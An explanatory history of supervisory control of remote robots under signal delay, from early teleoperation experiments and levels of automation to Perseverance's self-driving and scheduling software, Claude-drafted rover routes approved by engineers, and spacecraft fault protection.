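The operator plans the task before sending any command. They choose the block and the hole, check that the block will fit, and work out whether the arm can reach both without hitting anything. They also set limits, such as a grip of at most 5 newtons, and decide what the arm should do if it can't find the block.

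The operator turns the plan into steps that the computer can carry out. A simple computer might need six: lower the fingers around the block, close them until both touch it, lift it 5 centimetres, move it over the hole, lower it until it sinks below the surface, and open the fingers. A more capable computer could accept the whole order as one command. Ferrell and Sheridan point out that people find it hard to put very small steps into words, because they don't normally think about them.

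Monitoring can require much less data than steering. After a successful step, the operator may need to see only the word "OK". After a failure, the operator needs pictures and sensor readings to find the cause. Because of the delay, the information is already out of date when it arrives in both cases.

The operator can therefore intervene too late to help with the step that went wrong. Suppose the arm takes 90 seconds to move the block and something goes wrong at the start. On the Moon, a stop command can reach the arm about 3 seconds later, before most of the job is done. On Mars, the arm will have finished or failed more than 18 minutes before the command arrives. The operator can change only the next order there, so the instructions must include conditions for the arm to stop by itself.

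Learning means using the record of one order to improve later ones. If the block slipped at 5 newtons, the operator can raise the limit. If the arm needs the same correction every time, an engineer can add it to the computer's routine so the operator no longer has to think about it.

### Counting the round trips

By Sheridan and Ferrell's earlier rule, the student D.B. waited about 13 times per run while putting a simulated block into a hole by hand. The table compares that with two ways of giving the same job to a computer. It includes only the time spent waiting for signals, not the time for the arm to move or the operator to think.

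| Method | Round trips | Moon (2.6 s) | Low orbit through relays (6 s) | Mars example (20 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 13 | 34 s | 78 s | 4 h 20 min |
| Three commands, with a check after each | 3 | 8 s | 18 s | 1 h |
| One command for the whole job | 1 | 3 s | 6 s | 20 min |

Failures add round trips. Suppose the job has three steps and each works 90 per cent of the time. Checking after every step and repeating any that fail takes 3 ÷ 0.9 = 3.3 round trips on average. Ordering the whole job at once works 73 per cent of the time, so repeating the whole order after each failure takes 1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.4 round trips on average. The single command is still faster, provided the arm stops safely and the operator can start again. Checking between steps makes sense when a failure could do lasting damage, for example if the block might roll out of reach.

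Ferrell and Sheridan expected the best division of work between person and machine to change with the delay, and they sketched this pattern in a graph that was not based on measurements. With a short delay, direct control is fastest, because a person adapts easily and loses little time waiting. As the delay grows, the fastest method leaves more decisions to the machine. They left the completion time undefined at the far end of the graph, where the machine makes all the decisions, because a machine that could do any job alone would need the same goals and abilities as its supervisor.

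They understated the delay for Mars. Their figure of 2.6 seconds for the Moon covers the round trip, but the minimum of 188 seconds they gave for Mars is about the one-way travel time. The shortest round trip to Mars takes about twice that long.

### Three automatic routines

In the same simulation that produced the manual times, McCandlish tested whether a computer at the remote site would help. The operator could start any of three routines with a switch and stop it early. The first routine centred the fingers on the block, gripped it and lifted it. The second lowered the block until it touched the ground, recorded the height, and kept lifting and lowering the block until it sank below that height, which meant it had found the hole. The third set the block down, opened the fingers and checked that they were clear. The routines relied on simulated sensors for touch, load and speed.

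McCandlish chose these actions because they needed the most precision. The operator still had to bring the fingers to the block and carry it close to the hole. Two students, D.B. and K.C., did the task with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds. The table gives their averages. D.B. did the manual runs with the long delay twice, so that row has two figures.

| Delay | Routines available | D.B.: time | D.B.: commands | K.C.: time | K.C.: commands |
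|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None | 90.4 s | 20.0 | 90.7 s | 22.0 |
| 0 s | Second and third | 104.2 s | 18.2 | 104.5 s | 18.4 |
| 0 s | All three | 139.5 s | 18.7 | 128.5 s | 17.1 |
| 12.8 s | None | 260.0 s, later 210.2 s | 32.2, later 30.3 | 230.4 s | 24.2 |
| 12.8 s | Second and third | 235.9 s | 27.1 | 228.3 s | 18.4 |
| 12.8 s | All three | 207.3 s | 20.5 | 286.1 s | 16.4 |

With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both students, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The routines did not reliably save time. D.B. was much faster with them than in the first set of manual runs but only 3 seconds faster than in the second set, and K.C. was 56 seconds slower. Without a delay, the routines slowed both students by 40 to 55 per cent, which irritated them.

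With no delay, D.B. took 49 seconds longer with the routines than without them. By a rough calculation, if the routines had reduced D.B.'s waits from 13 to 3, they would have saved 10 × (12.8 + 0.2) = 130 seconds at the longest delay, for a net saving of 81 seconds. The actual saving was between 3 and 53 seconds, depending on which manual runs are used for comparison. K.C.'s times suggest that the routines did not reduce the number of waits, since each second of delay added 12.3 seconds to the task with the routines and 10.9 seconds without them.

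Operators still had to wait, partly because one routine did not lead directly into the next. The operator had to see that the fingers were near the block before starting the first routine, and that the block was near the hole before starting the second. Each check took at least one round trip. An operator could have saved time by sending the next order before seeing the result of the last, but would have had to trust that the last one had worked.

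Operators did not always have that trust. Ferrell and Sheridan report that the screen went blank while a routine was running unless the operator asked for a picture. When a routine had faults, operators often asked for one to check that the system was still working. McCandlish reports that operators wanted occasional snapshots to confirm that the arm was doing the right thing and not wasting time. Ferrell and Sheridan concluded that a remote computer should detect and diagnose its own errors, so that the operator has good reason to trust it.

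McCandlish had asked the students to use few commands, not to work quickly, and they did use few. At the long delay, both found the task much easier with the routines and looked less strained. Once D.B. was used to the routines, he or she objected to working without them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervisory control reduces effort than that it fails to save time. With only two operators, it can't settle either point for people in general.

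McCandlish also saw some evidence that the routines made people careless. In early trials, the students thought they only had to press switches, although they still had to judge distances and speeds. They used about as many commands as when they worked by hand. Ferrell and Sheridan add that operators did worse on the parts they still had to do themselves, and used the help to make the task easier rather than to improve their score.

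The later runs give less support to this worry. D.B. needed 17.2 commands to grasp and lift the block with no routines available, and 16.2 when the computer could do the rest of the job but not the grasp, so the prospect of help later had not made the manual part worse. With the long delay, D.B. failed 5 times while completing ten runs with all three routines, compared with 4 and 10 times in the two manual sets. McCandlish thought the number of failed runs was a sign of carelessness, but McCandlish's own test found no significant difference in failures.

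### Nuts, tools and soil samples

Supervisory control saved far more time in a test at the Stanford Research Institute. In *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, Hill and Bliss describe a seven-jointed arm that a small computer controlled through a simulated delay. Each instruction paired a condition with an action, such as opening the jaws if a fingertip sensor detected contact. The operator could combine 6 conditions with 17 actions to make 102 instructions, and could send them one at a time or as a stored program. A short sequence that stopped the arm and opened the jaws on contact took one round trip instead of three.

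The task was to unscrew a nut from a bolt 16 millimetres thick and drop it into a small container 40 centimetres away. For the automatic version, the operator moved the arm by hand to the container and stored that position, then stored another a few centimetres behind the nut. After gripping the nut, the operator started the program. The arm turned the nut once and tried to pull it back to the second stored position. If the arm got there, the nut was off, and the arm carried it to the container. If not, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again.

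With a delay of 2.6 seconds, the program cut the total time to less than a fifth of the manual time. Even with no delay, it was faster than manual control. The program itself took the same time in both cases because, once running, it did not depend on signals from the operator. Only the manual preparation took longer with the delay.

The nut is an ideal case for this method because it takes five or six turns to remove, and an operator working by hand must grip, turn, release and return each time, with waits throughout. The program replaced this sequence with one command, whereas McCandlish's routines returned control to the operator between steps. The saving is probably too large to be due to chance, but the only operator was Hill, who had helped build the system and did each version only twice.

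Around 1980, Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* reported a much bigger test, with 680 runs and no delay. Their system, SUPERMAN, used an Argonne arm and could learn a movement from a demonstration. It stored the movement relative to the object, so an operator who had taught it to remove one nut could place the hand on another nut elsewhere and tell the computer to repeat the movement.

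The six tasks were to fetch a tool from a rack, put it back, remove a nut, sort 13 samples into two buckets by size, open or close a valve, and dig soil. Operators watched through television cameras. They did the tasks with supervisory control and with four kinds of manual control: switches that moved the arm at fixed speeds, a joystick that varied its speed, and a handle whose position the arm copied, with and without force feedback. Three people did each of the first four tasks, and one experienced person did the last two.

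Supervisory control was faster overall than every kind of manual control except the handle with force feedback, which was slightly faster. It also led to fewer errors than manual control in every case. Brooks and Sheridan attribute the speed of the best manual method to people's ability to combine and adapt their movements smoothly. The computer moved more rigidly and needed time to calculate paths and check sensors. Untrained operators gained more from supervisory control than trained ones did.

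The sorting task also produced a new kind of mistake. The operator put the hand over a sample and pressed a button to choose a bucket, and the computer did the rest. Sometimes the operator pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the sample to the wrong bucket. Automating the movement had removed many chances to fumble it, but the computer could not detect a wrong choice.

Operators complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual runs, so the researchers gave them rests. The researchers noticed neither problem during the supervisory runs and ran those trials back to back. They had not planned this comparison, so it is only a hint that supervision might be less tiring, and it did not cover longer shifts, in which people may lose attention and skill.

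Brooks and Sheridan predicted that supervisory control would do even better with a delay, but they had not yet tested this. Their reasoning is sound, because a delay would not lengthen the computer's part of each task. The benefit would depend on the task, as the nut and the simulated block show. Fetching a tool from a fixed rack took one button press, so a delay would add a single round trip, but sorting 13 samples meant placing the hand 13 times, and each placement could need several waits.

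### Levels of automation

Supervisory control ranges from a gripper that stops on contact to a machine that runs for days without instructions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea arms and vehicles, and proposed a ten-level scale. The table paraphrases a slightly reworded version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

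| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
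| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

At levels 1 to 5, the machine can't act until the person has responded, so each decision takes at least one round trip. From level 7 upwards, it doesn't wait at all. At level 6, the person can veto the machine's proposal, but only if the time allowed is longer than the round trip plus the time they need to decide. With a 20-minute round trip to Mars, a machine that waits 15 minutes for a veto is in practice at level 7, because the veto can't arrive in time.

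A common objection is that a single number hides which decisions the machine makes. In the sorting task, the person chose the sample and the bucket, which would be level 1, while the computer closed the hand and carried the sample without asking, which would be level 7 or higher. Calling the whole system level 4 would describe neither part and would make the system look equivalent to one that recommends a bucket and leaves the person to move the arm.

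The 2000 paper dealt with part of this problem by separating four types of function, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A sample-sorting robot might point its own cameras and measure each sample automatically, recommend a bucket, and wait for approval before moving. Its automation would be high for gathering and analysing information and moderate for choosing an action, and designers could discuss changing one level without changing the others.

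Even four numbers leave a lot out. "Choosing an action" covers both the path of the arm and the decision to break a sample open, and a designer might want the computer to decide only the first. Levels can also change during a job, for example when the arm meets something unexpected. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board concluded that levels of autonomy were not much help in designing systems and advised the Defense Department to stop using them.

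The scale works well for one decision at a time. If a machine is at level 6 for choosing the next sample, with a 30-minute veto, an operator knows exactly who acts first and how long there is to object. But the critics are right about whole machines, because an average of the levels doesn't show whether the machine needs permission before taking an irreversible action.

### Why astronauts did the work

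Despite decades of promising experiments, space agencies mostly kept operators close to their robot arms. NASA developed remote arms for its nuclear rocket project during the 1960s, but after it cancelled the project, such work had little support through the 1970s. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) describes how astronauts, starting in 1981, controlled the Space Shuttle's arm by hand from inside the craft, following scripts they had practised on the ground. Signal delay hardly mattered because they were next to the arm.

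Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, reviewed thirty years of research and concluded that space programmes had tended to avoid the delay by not trying to control the arms from the ground. Sheridan thought the United States might have got further, at lower cost, if it had committed more to working through the delay. The review recommended a predictive display for moving the arm freely and, for contact, letting the arm control its own stiffness, perhaps with the wave method for force feedback. Sheridan considered supervisory control an option for any sufficiently predictable task and expected it to improve with better sensors and models.

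The Lunokhod crews and the ROTEX team had already shown that working from the ground was possible. The claim about cost is harder to judge. Astronauts' time is very expensive, but so are the sensors, models and testing that a ground-controlled arm needs, and an arm that damages a crewed spacecraft could kill the crew. Sheridan had also spent three decades developing the alternative. The judgement that agencies avoided the delay more than necessary is convincing for slow, predictable jobs in Earth orbit, where each wait lasts only seconds, but nobody can say how much money a different policy would have saved.

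Agencies could not avoid the delay for robots far beyond the Moon by putting an astronaut nearby. Fong and colleagues expected supervisory control, through command sequences prepared in advance, to remain the only practical way to run such robots from Earth.

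## How Mars rovers divide decisions with Earth

Since 1997, NASA has operated rovers on Mars by sending them prepared command sequences. The rovers' computers have gradually taken over more of the small decisions within each plan, such as which side of a rock to pass. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, makes more of these decisions than any earlier rover, and its engineers have published detailed records of how it works.

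### From one batch of data to the next

The planning day begins when an orbiter relays the rover's latest data to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Engineers check the rover's condition, how much of the last plan it completed and how much energy it has. Scientists study the new pictures and choose what to photograph, measure or drill. Specialists called rover planners then work out how to drive to each target, or place the arm on it, without hitting anything.

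The team combines these requests into one plan and runs it through a simulator that contains the rover's own software. Engineers first considered simulating every way the day might go, but settled on the most likely one, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The team also checks the commands against about 800 rules for safe operation. NASA's antennas then send the plan to Mars. The rover carries it out, sleeping between activities to save energy, and sends its results to an orbiter for the next planning day.

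Just after landing, the teams for Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity needed two shifts, or 16 hours, to prepare each plan. Perseverance's team aimed for 5 hours, and by March 2025 it averaged just under 6 hours for a one-sol plan. Weekend plans cover three sols, so the rover goes longer without new instructions. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that Perseverance carried out 384 plans over 656 sols with its newest scheduling software, an average of 1.7 sols per plan.

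Because each plan takes so long to prepare, saving one planning cycle can matter more than making the rover move faster. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, gives the example of grinding a flat patch on a rock, which used to take three cycles. In the first, the rover took close-up pictures while people looked for a safe spot. In the second, it ground the patch, blew away the dust and photographed the result. In the third, it held two instruments over the patch, one of them only 2.55 centimetres above the surface.

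A new program on Earth cut the time needed to check each possible spot from hours to seconds, so the team could usually skip the first cycle. Without the close-up pictures, the team knew less precisely where the drill would land. Where a mistake would only waste time, they planned for 87 per cent of likely positions instead of 99.7 per cent. They kept the stricter standard for anything that could damage the rover. They also kept the pause between grinding and measuring, because rocks sometimes break unpredictably. The rover completed its next six patches in two cycles each, although its authority and the signal delay had not changed.

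### Learning to drive without stopping

Rover planners can specify a drive in detail only over ground they can see well enough in pictures. To go farther in one sol, the rover has to find hazards itself. All of NASA's Mars rovers have had some ability to do this, but the early ones had to stop often to compute their next move. Sojourner stopped every 13 centimetres and Spirit and Opportunity about every half metre, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023).

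Small, sharp rocks began making holes in Curiosity's wheels early in the mission, and the rover's self-driving software did not avoid them. JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* quotes a team member as saying that this kept Curiosity from using the software.

Perseverance has tougher wheels, faster cameras and a second computer for processing images, so it can plan its path while moving. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that up to December 2025 it averaged 93 metres an hour when steering itself and 82 when following an exact path from Earth. Planners therefore lose no time by letting it steer.

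The table shows the distances as of October 2026. Most of the figures come from JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

| Rover | Landed | Distance driven | How it checked the ground when driving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | About 100 m | Stopped every 13 cm and measured 20 points |
| Spirit | 2004 | 7.7 km | Stopped about every 0.5 m |
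| Opportunity | 2004 | 45.16 km | Stopped about every 0.5 m |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 38.07 km | Seldom did so, because of wheel damage |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 45.22 km | Measures 600,000 points at each look, while moving |

### How AutoNav finds a path

Before Perseverance drives, people study pictures from orbit and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also draw zones that the rover must stay inside or keep out of. The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, then finds a path from one waypoint to the next within those limits.

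The rover navigates to a waypoint in a repeating cycle. Two cameras photograph the ground ahead, and the computer uses the small differences between their pictures to calculate distances and build a 3D map. It then scores possible paths across the map, for example by how directly they lead to the waypoint and how rough the ground is.

Next, the computer checks whether the rover would clear the ground on a promising path. Because wheels slip, it calculates a box of possible positions for each wheel after about a metre of driving, and makes the box larger where it predicts more slip. It then checks for hazards anywhere in the boxes, such as a wheel dropping into a hollow or a rock touching the rover's belly. If a path passes, the rover follows it while the cameras take the next pictures. Otherwise, it stops and waits for instructions.

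Suppose a rock stands 15 centimetres to the side of a wheel's expected position. If the box extends 10 centimetres to each side, the path is clear. On loose sand the box might extend 20 centimetres, and the computer would have to treat the wheel as able to climb the rock. AutoNav would then look for another path, even though the rover might have passed safely.

To catch errors in these predictions, the rover separately measures its actual tilt eight times a second and stops if the tilt exceeds a fixed limit. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed this kind of fast loop, which the distance to Earth does not affect.

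AutoNav did well in a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in 2023. The straight route was 520 metres long, but the rover drove 759 metres, largely to avoid rocks too small to see from orbit. The extra distance shows how much of the route people could not have planned from orbital pictures. JPL reports that the self-driving took six sols, and that one of the rover's planners thought Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more sols, though this estimate was not tested.

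### Keeping track of position

Perseverance measures its movement by comparing successive pictures of the ground. This works 99.83 per cent of the time, but it needs visible features. In late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so plain that the method failed 34 times, 42 per cent of all its failures up to December 2025. Two drives ended early. For the third, rover planners relaxed the safety rule to require only one success every 20 metres. They judged this safe because the ground was firm and the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward.

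Small errors in position also add up during a long drive. To be safe, AutoNav enlarges the forbidden zones as its uncertainty grows, until no path is left and the drive ends. The team has therefore enabled the rover to find its position by matching its pictures to an orbital map, which reduces the uncertainty to 1 or 2 metres.

The matching runs on a commercial processor that engineers had installed to communicate with the mission's helicopter. It is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, but it has no protection against radiation, and some of its memory has become unreliable. The rover therefore repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. In its first full use, on 2 February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two agreed, so the rover updated its position without help from Earth.

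### Two months without AutoNav

In March 2024, Perseverance entered rough ground where AutoNav could not find an acceptable path. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see that the ground was safe. Verma and colleagues report an average of 43 metres per drive in this period, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav. The gap overstates AutoNav's advantage because the ground was also harder, but it does show how short drives become when people have to check all of the ground in advance.

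AutoNav had failed partly because people had set its limits cautiously. It could not plan a path that would tilt the rover more than 16 degrees, and it had to leave 25 centimetres of clearance under the belly. The team found that 20 centimetres was enough. They also raised the tilt limit to 20 degrees and later, after running thousands of simulated drives, to 24. The separate limit at which the rover stops itself stayed at 25 degrees.

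The rover could then drive itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees, though it still sometimes stopped because of slipping. After three years of evidence about how it behaved, people had changed a few numbers to relax limits that AutoNav could not relax itself.

### What "90 per cent autonomous" means

JPL often says Perseverance has driven about 90 per cent of its distance autonomously. That figure includes some driving in which the rover's own map did not affect its route. Verma and colleagues give the distances up to September 2024, when the rover had driven almost 30 kilometres.

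| What the rover did | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 22.3 km | 75% |
| Mapped the ground but followed the path from Earth | 4.6 km | 15% |
| Mapped the ground and was ready to stop for a hazard | 0.2 km | 1% |
| Followed the path from Earth without mapping | 2.7 km | 9% |

The first three rows make up the "autonomous" 91 per cent. The rover chose its own path for only 75 per cent, between waypoints that people had set. That share was still 75 per cent in December 2025, after more than 42 kilometres.

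AutoNav evaluated the ground over 88 per cent of Perseverance's first 17.7 kilometres, according to a 2023 paper by Verma's team in *Science Robotics*. JPL uses the same measure for its more recent figure of over 90 per cent, and gives about 5 per cent for Spirit and Opportunity. The usual figure for Curiosity is about 6 per cent, but it is unclear which kinds of driving that includes. Differences in measurement can't explain the large gap between Perseverance and the older rovers, but the rise from 88 to over 90 per cent is too small to mean much.

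All these shares measure distance, so they give most weight to long, easy drives. People tend to take over on difficult ground, where the rover moves slowly and mistakes are more likely. A rover that drives itself for 75 per cent of the distance therefore does not necessarily make 75 per cent of the hard decisions.

### Rearranging the day

Driving is only one part of a plan, and until 5 October 2023 people also fixed the time of every activity. They could not know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time. When an activity finished early, Perseverance often stayed awake with nothing to do. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the On Board Planner, the software that replaced these fixed times.

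People still choose the activities and write the commands for each one. They also set the earliest and latest times each activity can start, which activities must come before it, and how far the battery may run down. Within those limits, the rover's planner decides when each activity starts, when to warm up the motors and instruments it needs, and when the main computer sleeps.

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, and when one ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also runs the planner about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the planner runs about 16 times per sol on average, with a range of 5 to 55. Between runs, a simpler process checks every second whether the next activity can start early or needs to wait.

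A modern phone has about 50 times the computing power of the rover's main computer. So to finish in less than a minute, the planner adds activities to the schedule one at a time and never moves one it has already placed, which means it can miss a better arrangement. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that operators may find the planner surprisingly "dumb" because it usually starts an activity as early as the limits allow, even when waiting would save energy.

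The planner is most useful when something goes wrong. On two sols soon after its introduction, faults interrupted the collection of a rock sample. Each time, the planner cancelled the heating and waking time for the rest of the work, which saved nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge, so the team could try again without using a sol to recharge. The third attempt worked, and the rover had enough energy left for a drive of more than 300 metres in the same weekend plan. Verma and colleagues estimate that under the old system, the rover would have needed at least three more planning cycles to get that far.

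In another case, part of the arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than engineers had predicted. Under the old system, the rover would have tried to move the arm on schedule and stopped with a fault because it was too cold. The planner instead waited for the arm to warm up, which saved two planning cycles.

The planner can change the order of activities only where people have allowed it, and it cannot change the purpose of the day. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that people don't have time to prepare several versions of a plan, so the team won't find that the rover has drilled a rock when it was supposed to drive.

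### Earning trust in the planner

Work on the planner began in 2016, more than four years before the landing, and the main tests began in October 2021. By then the rover had been on Mars for several months, so engineers could convert real plans from the old system and run them through the new one. They also tested individual functions, such as heating and recovery from faults. The tests ranged from quick simulations on an ordinary computer to full rehearsals with a copy of the rover on Earth. Engineers also proved that the scheduling program would always finish its calculations.

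*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes three trials of the planner on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleeping, waking, heating and communication. In the third, the planner ran real activities for a whole sol. More than 150 people took a training course, and for the first six months a specialist in the planner joined each shift.

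At first, the planner could shift activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. Once operators trusted it, they let it change the order and add optional activities if time and energy allowed. Some of its functions will never be used because the team decided they were not worth testing.

The team had also agreed on conditions for going back to the old system, including planning shifts that stayed too long and any sign of trouble with heating. By January 2025, the mission had recorded 159 problems, 25 of them related to the new system. Six of those 25 involved activities that failed. None made the team go back, though it still uses the old system for software updates, when Mars is behind the Sun, and after the rover has shut down its normal work to protect itself.

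### What the planner gained

In its first year, the planner saved about 10 per cent of all the energy from the rover's nuclear generator. That was more than 20 per cent of the energy left after essentials such as communication and heating. Starting drives earlier and letting them run later also added nearly 800 metres of driving.

About half of the energy the rover saved went unused. Verma and colleagues attribute this mainly to cautious forecasts on Earth, which led people to request less work than the battery could support. By then, people's estimates of what the rover could do were often the main limit on its work. Even at its lowest, the battery's charge was more than 12 percentage points above the limit, enough for over 200 metres of driving. In total, the rover discarded more than twice as much energy as it used for driving.

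People on Earth can request optional activities without counting on the rover having enough energy for them. Chien found that the rover completed 96 per cent of these activities over more than 300 sols, which increased the total number of activities by about 7.7 per cent. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that science productivity rose by more than 10 per cent.

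These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. None comes from a direct comparison, because the same sols can't be run twice on Mars, once with each system. The energy savings are the most convincing, because engineers know how long the old system would have kept the heaters and computer on. The effect on science is harder to isolate, because the ground, the targets and the team's experience also changed.

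### Choosing what to study

The rover can also choose some scientific targets. Software called AEGIS searches its pictures for rocks that match criteria set by scientists, then points an instrument at the best match. AEGIS went into use on the older rovers in 2010, on Curiosity in 2016 and on Perseverance in 2022, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. Perseverance's X-ray instrument, PIXL, can similarly spend longer on a spot if its first readings look interesting.

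Choosing its own rocks to measure lets the rover collect useful data after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen where it stopped. A poor choice wastes a little time and energy, and scientists can still choose a different rock the next day. Drilling a sample uses up one of a limited number of tubes, so people choose which rocks to drill.

### Two routes planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that an AI model had drafted. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first drives on another world planned by AI. The model, Anthropic's Claude, ran on Earth.

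JPL's engineers gave Claude pictures and slope data from orbit, and information from years of rover driving. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* describes how Claude identified hazards, built a route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft. Claude wrote the revised route in the language rover planners use for commands.

Engineers then reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than orbital ones, so the engineers adjusted the path. JPL states that Claude used the same images and data as human planners, but according to Anthropic's account, it had not seen those ground-level pictures. JPL also says the route was created without input from human planners, which is true only of the draft.

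The team ran the finished commands through its usual simulator, which checked more than 500,000 variables, and sent them to Mars. After that, the drives worked like any other. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* notes that AutoNav can leave the planned route if it detects an unexpected hazard.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Draft of the waypoints | Claude, on Earth |
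| Changes after review | JPL's engineers |
| Test of the commands | JPL's simulator |
| Approval to send them | People at JPL |
| Exact path between waypoints | AutoNav, on Mars |

Claude automated part of the planning on Earth for these drives, but the rover gained no new authority. It still received waypoints, and AutoNav worked within the same kinds of limits as before. Claude's part was at level 5 on the ten-level scale, where a computer's proposal goes ahead only if a person approves it.

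Two successful drives show that Claude could draft a usable route with expert help, but not how often it would make a serious mistake or how many of its mistakes the engineers and the simulator would catch. The engineers estimate that using Claude could halve the time it takes to plan a route. Even then, the planning day would shrink by less than half, because choosing targets, scheduling and checking also take time.

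### How much of this is due to delay?

Mars rovers have to make some decisions themselves because of the signal delay between Mars and Earth. On its longest drive, in June 2025, Perseverance steered itself for 403 metres in one sol. At the rover's average speed, the drive took a little over four hours. If AutoNav had needed approval from Earth for each metre, with a 20-minute round trip, the waiting alone would have taken 134 hours. The delay is the same now as it was in 1997, so it can't explain why the rovers drive themselves so much more than they used to.

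Delay matters much less for bigger decisions. A 400-metre drive needs about four waypoints, so waiting for Earth to choose each one would add only 80 minutes. Earth would also have time to provide each of the 16 or so new schedules per sol. People don't make these decisions during the sol because they would need constant contact with the rover and enough staff to respond at once. Waiting would also use energy because the rover would have to stay awake.

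Better computers explain much of the change in driving. Opportunity and Perseverance worked with the same delay, but Opportunity had to stop to process its pictures. Maimone and colleagues attribute Perseverance's faster progress partly to its extra computing power. Other hardware, such as Curiosity's wheels, also mattered.

They also credit the mission's goals. Perseverance collects samples from sites that are far apart, so it has good reason to make long drives. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes a period in 2022 when the team put driving ahead of science to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 kilometres away. At other times the rover stays in one place for many sols. By October 2026 it had driven 45.22 kilometres in 2,006 sols, an average of about 23 metres per sol. Lunokhod 1, steered by a crew on Earth, averaged about 30 metres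 a day on the Moon more than 50 years earlier. Perseverance can cover more than ten times that distance in a sol, but it spends most of its time on other work.

Limited staffing has both encouraged rover autonomy and slowed its development. A team working one short shift benefits from a rover that needs less detailed instructions, but engineers have to build and test the software for it. In February 2024, JPL laid off 570 people, including nine from the team that runs Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling. The remaining staff put other work aside to keep every planning shift covered. One suspended project would have let the rover drive itself to a rock and place instruments near it without waiting for people to check the ground, saving a planning cycle each time.

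## When Earth cannot step in

A Mars rover that stops in front of a rock can usually wait a day for new instructions, but some faults leave much less time. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, which orbited Saturn. Its signals took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve had failed to close after gas flowed into the fuel tanks, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first warning arrived, so the spacecraft had to be able to respond by itself.

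### Detect, isolate, make safe

Engineers call this ability fault protection. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the practice JPL followed on Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini. Engineers put a response on board only if people on Earth could not realistically carry it out or the fault needed action within two weeks. Either way, people on Earth diagnosed the cause and returned the spacecraft to normal operation.

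The first step is detection, in which a program called a monitor compares a reading with a limit. One bad reading may be a passing disturbance, so many monitors respond only after several in a row. Perseverance's computer, for example, waited for 25 missed signals before switching radios. Requiring more bad readings reduces false alarms but slows the response. Where a false alarm could do serious harm, such as cutting the link to Earth, JPL required two independent detections.

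The software then isolates the fault by turning off the suspect unit and switching to a backup. It tries mild remedies before severe ones. JPL assumed in its designs that only one fault would happen at a time and that it could not spread to the backup.

If the problem needs a person, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its current command sequence, shuts off nonessential equipment and rotates to an angle that keeps its temperature safe. It also usually switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but needs less precise aiming. Protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then sending data. JPL required spacecraft to be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks. The spacecraft did not restart the abandoned sequence on their own.

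A spacecraft can also lose contact while all its readings look normal, for example if someone on Earth turns off its receiver by mistake. The only symptom is then that commands stop arriving, so the spacecraft runs a timer that restarts with each command. If the timer runs out, the software tries to restore the link, for instance by switching receivers or antennas. Morgan notes that most fault responses eventually disable themselves so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. The command-loss response instead repeats until a command arrives.

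### Ten days before Pluto

On 4 July 2015, the New Horizons probe went into safe mode ten days before its only pass by Pluto. Signals took 4.5 hours each way. The table combines times from NASA and Lakdawalla's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (2015) with two times calculated from the signal delay.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, about 9:25 am | The main computer overloads (calculated) |
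| 1:54 pm | Controllers lose the signal |
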